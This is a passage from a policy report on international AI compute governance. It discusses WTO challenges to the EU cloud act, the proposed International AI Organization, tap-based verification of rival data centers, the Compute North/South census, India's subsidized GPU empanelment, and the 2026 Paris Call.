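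When WTO panels decide whether a measure is necessary, they usually consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative would work equally well. Under the WTO's services agreement, a government can invoke the public order exception only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A panel hearing a dispute over public contracts might well apply a similar standard.

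Level 2 would be fairly easy to defend because any company can qualify if it protects the data and the service. Level 1 restricts trade only slightly for companies that already have data centers in the EU, but the Commission would struggle to show that public order requires a library catalog to be stored locally.

Level 3 is the most open to challenge. The United States would argue that level 2 is a less restrictive alternative and that no American company is known to have handed over European government data. The EU could answer that technical safeguards may fail when the parent company still owns the business. It could also cite the prosecutor at the International Criminal Court who reportedly lost access to his email after US sanctions. The EU's argument is reasonable for police files or power grid control systems but weak for routine records.

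Some parts of the proposal would make the EU's defense harder. The last two conditions for associated countries concern market access for European companies, which is unrelated to whether a foreign government can read a hospital's data. The Commission also wants the law to strengthen European industry and complains about EU providers' low market share. An opponent would quote these passages as evidence of protectionism. The exclusion of hardware might also weaken the defense, since a panel could ask why foreign software threatens public order when foreign chips don't.

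Warso and Irion's main recommendation is that Parliament remove the public order threshold or at least define it broadly. Removing it would bring more services under the higher levels, but it would also take away the Commission's legal justification for excluding foreign companies. A broad definition with a separate assessment of each activity would be easier to defend.

A formal ruling may never come, because the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019 and the losing side could block a decision by appealing. American tariffs or other retaliation would be a more immediate danger, and EPRS notes that the United States has increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules.

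### Parliament and Council

The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, have equal power over the proposal, according to the Parliament's summary of the legislative file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. They had not agreed on a final text by late November 2026.

Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal on November 11. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026), they want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own tech industry grow and compete globally. The plan to speed up data center construction is controversial. Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, argues that the Commission has adopted the tech giants' view of AI against the wishes of many Europeans, and welcomes Parliament's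 report as a step away from that view.

In December 2025, the Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services that would address the reach of foreign laws. Governments therefore supported the general idea before they saw the proposal. Agreeing on the details will probably be harder, given the dispute over ownership rules in EUCS.

The Commission's powers are also disputed. It would choose the associated countries, settle disagreements between national authorities and overrule governments' risk assessments. Warso and Irion fear that this would expose decisions about cloud security to geopolitical pressure. For example, the United States could demand associated status as part of a trade deal. Warso and Irion would give the coordinating role to an independent board of national authorities, and require the Commission to consult the public and publish its reasons before it approved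 a country. Publishing the reasons would be an easy improvement, since it would force the Commission to explain how a country with laws like the CLOUD Act met the conditions.

The law would apply one year after it entered into force. If it entered into force in mid-2027, public bodies would have to follow the purchasing rules from mid-2028, and some that needed a new provider could take until mid-2029 to switch.

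## Proposals for international certification, and access for countries without AI chips

In existing schemes, a government or the EU certifies companies and services on its own terms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that an international body certify whole countries, and that the body's members restrict trade in chips and AI products with countries that fail certification. Nobody has set up such a body. The proposal raises two problems that national schemes mostly avoid: how rival powers could check each other, and what certification can offer countries with hardly any AI chips.

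### Certifying countries instead of companies

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies. The system would cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

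Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which each country would license three things:

- Models: any training run above a threshold such as 10^24 operations. The developer would have to describe the data, hardware and training method in advance, and the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
- Developers: companies that train models above some amount of computing power. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules in the past.
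- Data centers: sites with more than about 1,000 data center chips. Operators would account for every such chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. At its rated peak, Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 operations in about six minutes. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to keep adjusting the threshold.

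Members would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. In the strictest version, a country could be certified only if it wrote both restrictions into its own law. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would rather leave enforcement to others. A government would have to change its law to avoid enforcing the rules, and would then risk losing its own certificate. But the system would depend on a few large markets, and might collapse if one of them left.

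Certifying whole countries also penalizes companies for their government's failures. If a country stopped funding its AI regulator, a careful developer there could lose its foreign customers and its supply of chips without breaking any rules.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues modeled the IAIO on three existing organizations. All three audit governments, and none can punish them directly.

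| Organization | What it examines | What others do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a government oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft | Aviation regulators can ban that country's airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | How well a government applies shipping rules | Ports can refuse or detain its ships, and delay ships that have used its ports |
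| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether laws against money laundering exist and work | Banks and governments treat listed countries with more caution |

In aviation, for example, ICAO publishes how well each country meets its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses countries against those standards and can ban a failing country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so governments have a strong reason to comply if their airlines want to fly to the largest markets. ICAO also helps countries improve. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

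FATF assesses 11 practical outcomes as well as the text of a country's laws, because a government can pass a good law and then ignore it. An AI certificate would need a similar test of what happens in practice.

The analogy with aviation works best for the division of labor between an international body and national regulators. The international body can judge a regulator without learning the secrets of the companies that the regulator oversees, and countries with leading AI companies would probably accept nothing more intrusive. Access to large markets would also be a strong incentive in AI, as it is in aviation.

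Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. An aircraft arrives at a known airport with its country of registration painted on the side, but a customs officer can't tell where a developer trained the model inside an accounting program, and a model that anyone can download doesn't go through customs. The boundary between civilian and military use is also weaker for AI, since the same data center can train a chatbot and a targeting system.

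The politics are also harder than in aviation. The major powers are competing with each other in AI and don't agree on what makes an advanced model safe enough, whereas they all want airliners to land safely and can draw on decades of crash investigations. The import ban would also be least credible against the United States, the most important country. Five American companies own most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks, so few members could do without American AI if the United States failed its audit.

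Trager and colleagues also consider starting with a club of friendly countries. Such a club could agree faster and share more information, but countries outside it would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate.

### Checking a rival's data centers

The IAIO would rely on each country's regulator to inspect local companies. These inspections would not reassure other governments that suspect the regulator of helping those companies cheat. For example, if the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large models, neither would trust the other's inspectors, and China would be unlikely to trust an attestation signed with Nvidia's keys.

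A working draft from 2026 describes a system for this situation. It adds equipment to existing data centers, so nobody has to wait for new chips such as flexHEG:

1. The operator arranges its AI chips so that all data entering or leaving a group of them travels over monitored cables.
2. Optical splitters copy this traffic to network taps, which are simple devices supplied by the inspecting country. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic and send out only those. The operator keeps the original data.
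3. The inspecting country later picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator can't substitute other data, because the hashes would no longer match.
4. The operator loads the data into isolated computers on its own premises. These re-run the computation, confirm that it gives the recorded result and check whether it broke the agreed rules.
5. Only a short answer in an agreed format, such as "compliant", goes to the inspecting country.

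Each side brings its own computers to the audit and compares the results. The operator also receives a copy of everything the other side's devices send out, so it can check that they aren't leaking secrets. Both countries have to trust only simple optical components with no computing logic, which either side can examine in a laboratory. Guards, cameras and occasional inspections would protect the equipment from tampering.

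Re-running a computation exactly is hard. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The operator would have to record details such as how many requests a chip processed together. Even then, a faulty chip could cause a mismatch, so the two countries would need a procedure for telling an accident from an attempt to cheat.

Checking records at random is efficient, as it is for a laboratory that samples a shipment of H200s. If 0.1% of the records showed violations, inspectors who checked 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3,000) of finding at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center. Inspectors might miss a few forbidden requests, but a large training run would occupy many chips for weeks and leave many records for them to find.

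All this applies only to data centers that the inspecting country knows about. Critics of the draft objected that a government could work with its own companies to build secret ones without taps. The draft's author agreed, but left the problem out of the design because the solutions are more political than technical.

The objection is very serious, because a hidden site could train one of the most capable models with a tiny share of the world's AI chips. A register that accounted for 99% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would still miss 200,000. Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train such a model at 10,000 to 100,000, so the missing chips would be enough for between two and 20 secret clusters.

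Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of chip owners, with a unique number for each chip. New chips would be the easiest to include, but even then American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and Chinese inspectors would want the same access in return. The register would also have to include the millions of chips already sold, some of them smuggled. Inspectors would have to see broken chips destroyed, because an operator could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

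Governments could also search for hidden sites. Besides satellite photographs, Ansari discusses electricity records and infrared images, which can reveal a data center's heat. But neither heat nor power use distinguishes AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

After the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to consider intelligence that governments shared with it. An AI agreement would probably need a similar way to receive intelligence, along with a right to visit suspicious buildings. Some of these would be military sites, where governments would resist visits most.

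The search, like tamper protection on a chip, only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. This may be enough to enforce a modest limit on training, but it would be a much weaker deterrent if a government believed that one secret model could give it a decisive military advantage.

### Which countries have AI chips

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the companies that own at least three-quarters of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks, and most other countries would have little computing power to declare.

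Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map where cloud companies offer AI chips to the public. In October 2023, they went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each "cloud region", a cluster of connected data centers in one area, they recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent. They then sorted countries into three groups:

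- Compute North: countries with at least one region offering the A100 or H100, which are suitable for training advanced models.
- Compute South: countries offering only the older V100, which is more useful for running models.
- Compute Desert: countries with no AI chips in the public cloud.

A follow-up study by the same researchers added three European providers, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

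| | October 2023 | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Of these, with chips suitable for training | 17 | 24 |
| Of these, with chips only for running models | 13 | 9 |

More than 150 countries remain in the Compute Desert. In the follow-up, Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only African one. The United States had 26 cloud regions with AI chips, China 22 and the EU 27.

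US export controls help explain why China had no H100s in the first census, but not why most other countries had older chips. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues attributed this to demand. Developers can usually send a training job to a distant data center without much loss, so cloud companies put their best chips where the first large customers were. But some uses, such as voice assistants, need quick answers, which is a reason to run models closer to users.

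The census has large gaps. It counts regions where a customer can rent a chip, so a region with a few H100s counts the same as one with thousands. The OECD now collects similar data automatically and sorts chips by whether they can train, adapt or only run models, but it can't count the chips either.

Both studies also leave out private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland counted as a Compute Desert in 2023, although its LUMI supercomputer has 11,912 AMD chips. So did the UAE, less than two years before it agreed to host a 5-gigawatt AI site. The categories therefore indicate fairly well what an ordinary developer can rent locally, but they are a poor guide to what a rich government can build.

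### What a country can certify without a data center

A country in the Compute North could require developers to have their data and algorithms certified before training on its territory, while one in the Compute South could control which models run on local machines. Lehdonvirta and colleagues see few ways for poorer countries in the Compute Desert to influence AI through computing power.

Countries without AI chips can still set conditions for AI products sold to their citizens, or demand audit rights when their ministries buy foreign cloud services. But their officials can't enter the data center, count the chips or cut off a customer, so they have to rely on a certificate from the host country or the provider. A company may also leave a small market rather than pay for a separate audit, so these countries would do better to share one set of requirements.

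The IAIO could monitor companies for governments that can't afford their own inspectors. This would help countries that are starting to attract data centers, but not countries that have none.

Countries can also gain influence by hosting data centers. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that countries in the Global South could host sites that matter for AI governance, because they often have more space at lower cost. It discusses a minimum of about 10 megawatts for a data center that could train the most capable models. That figure is now far too low, since the computers at Colossus 2 draw more than 100 times as much. A country would need enormous amounts of electricity and capital to host such a training site, although much smaller sites can run models.

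Even then, the host would share control with the owner's government. American companies run 87 AI computing hubs worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Most of those hubs must be outside the United States, which has only 26 in total. The Oxford researchers say a country has the most control when domestic companies also operate its data centers. In their data, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that standard.

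### India's approved suppliers

India has used an approval process to expand its supply of computing power. In March 2024, its government launched the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years, part of which subsidizes access to AI chips. The government invited private companies to join a list of approved suppliers, which Indian officials call "empanelment", rather than building its own data centers.

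Applicants had to run the chips in India and meet minimums for annual revenue and for the chips' speed and memory. The government reportedly halved the revenue requirement to ₹500 million (about $6 million) so that smaller companies could bid. Suppliers also had to match the lowest price offered for each type of chip.

In the first round, in January 2025, ten companies offered 18,693 chips, including almost 13,000 H100s. The average price was about ₹116 ($1.34) per chip per hour. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible users such as startups, researchers and students. By late 2025, the government reported about 38,000 chips and an average subsidized price of ₹65 (roughly $0.75) an hour.

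India's scheme counts as certification because users and officials rely on the government's finding. But it checks whether a supplier can deliver useful computing power at a low price, whereas BIS wants to know whether someone will misuse that power. Indian officials examine users mainly to decide who should get the subsidy. A supplier that lost its approval would lose subsidized customers, but it could keep its chips and sell to others.

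The program is large enough to matter within India. The startup Sarvam received access to 4,096 H100s, which could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about five weeks at 40% of their rated peak. But even if every chip in the program were as powerful as an H100, the program would have only about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power.

India decides which companies may join the list, but those companies still need foreign chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that replacing American clouds with national data centers only moves a country's dependence to another part of the American supply chain. That is true of the chips, but with data centers in India, the government can set prices, favor local researchers and keep existing machines running during a dispute, which it could not do if Indian developers rented chips in the United States.

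### Does certification entrench the chip producers?

Critics could say that certification turns an industrial lead into lasting political power. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman about networks such as the SWIFT system for bank messages. In their theory, whoever controls the hub of such a network can observe all its users and cut off those it wants to punish. Certification could strengthen both powers. The US government can learn from a customer list who is using a foreign data center, and the threat of losing certification gives the operator a reason to obey.

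The IAIO would not remove this imbalance. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Without those countries, the organization would have little to regulate and few chips to withhold. But they would have the most influence over the standard and also gain the most from keeping competitors out.

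Defenders of certification can answer that reliable buyers would be worse off without it, because the US government may refuse them if it can't tell them from front companies. A certificate gives these buyers a way to prove they are reliable. G42 got its chips only after it dropped Chinese suppliers and accepted monitoring, and Singapore responded to the November 2026 rule by asking for "trusted access".

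This is a good answer for countries that would otherwise be refused, but it assumes that the restriction was justified. Companies in Malaysia and Brazil could buy chips without a license until November 2026. For them, a certificate would only return some of the access they had just lost. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put much of the world in the same position.

Neither argument has much to do with the shortage of AI chips in most of the Compute Desert. Kenya isn't among the countries where AI chips generally need a US license, yet cloud companies in the census offered none there. The more likely obstacles are a lack of money, electricity and local demand, and certification provides none of these. Trager and colleagues do say the IAIO or a separate organization should help spread the benefits of AI. A program that paid for chip time, as India's does, would help these countries more than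 making certification easier.

Certification would also be easier to defend if it came with duties for the chip producers. They could publish the standard, give reasons for each refusal and let an independent panel hear appeals. They could also promise not to withdraw a compliant country's access over an unrelated dispute. Neither BIS's program for foreign data centers nor its UAE list includes such a promise.

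### What governments signed in 2026

The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, does not appear to create any certification. Its text describes safe AI as a "common responsibility". The French government published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States and China did not sign it.

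The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, and the signatories supported outside testing "where appropriate" and sharing warnings about serious incidents. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that, according to President Macron, participants in the Paris talks also wanted independent public assessments of advanced models. Such assessments could one day support certification of models. But the call sets no common risk limits for models, and none of the reported commitments concerns who may own chips or operate a data center. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

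Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, which followed six days later, doesn't appear to contain any certification either.
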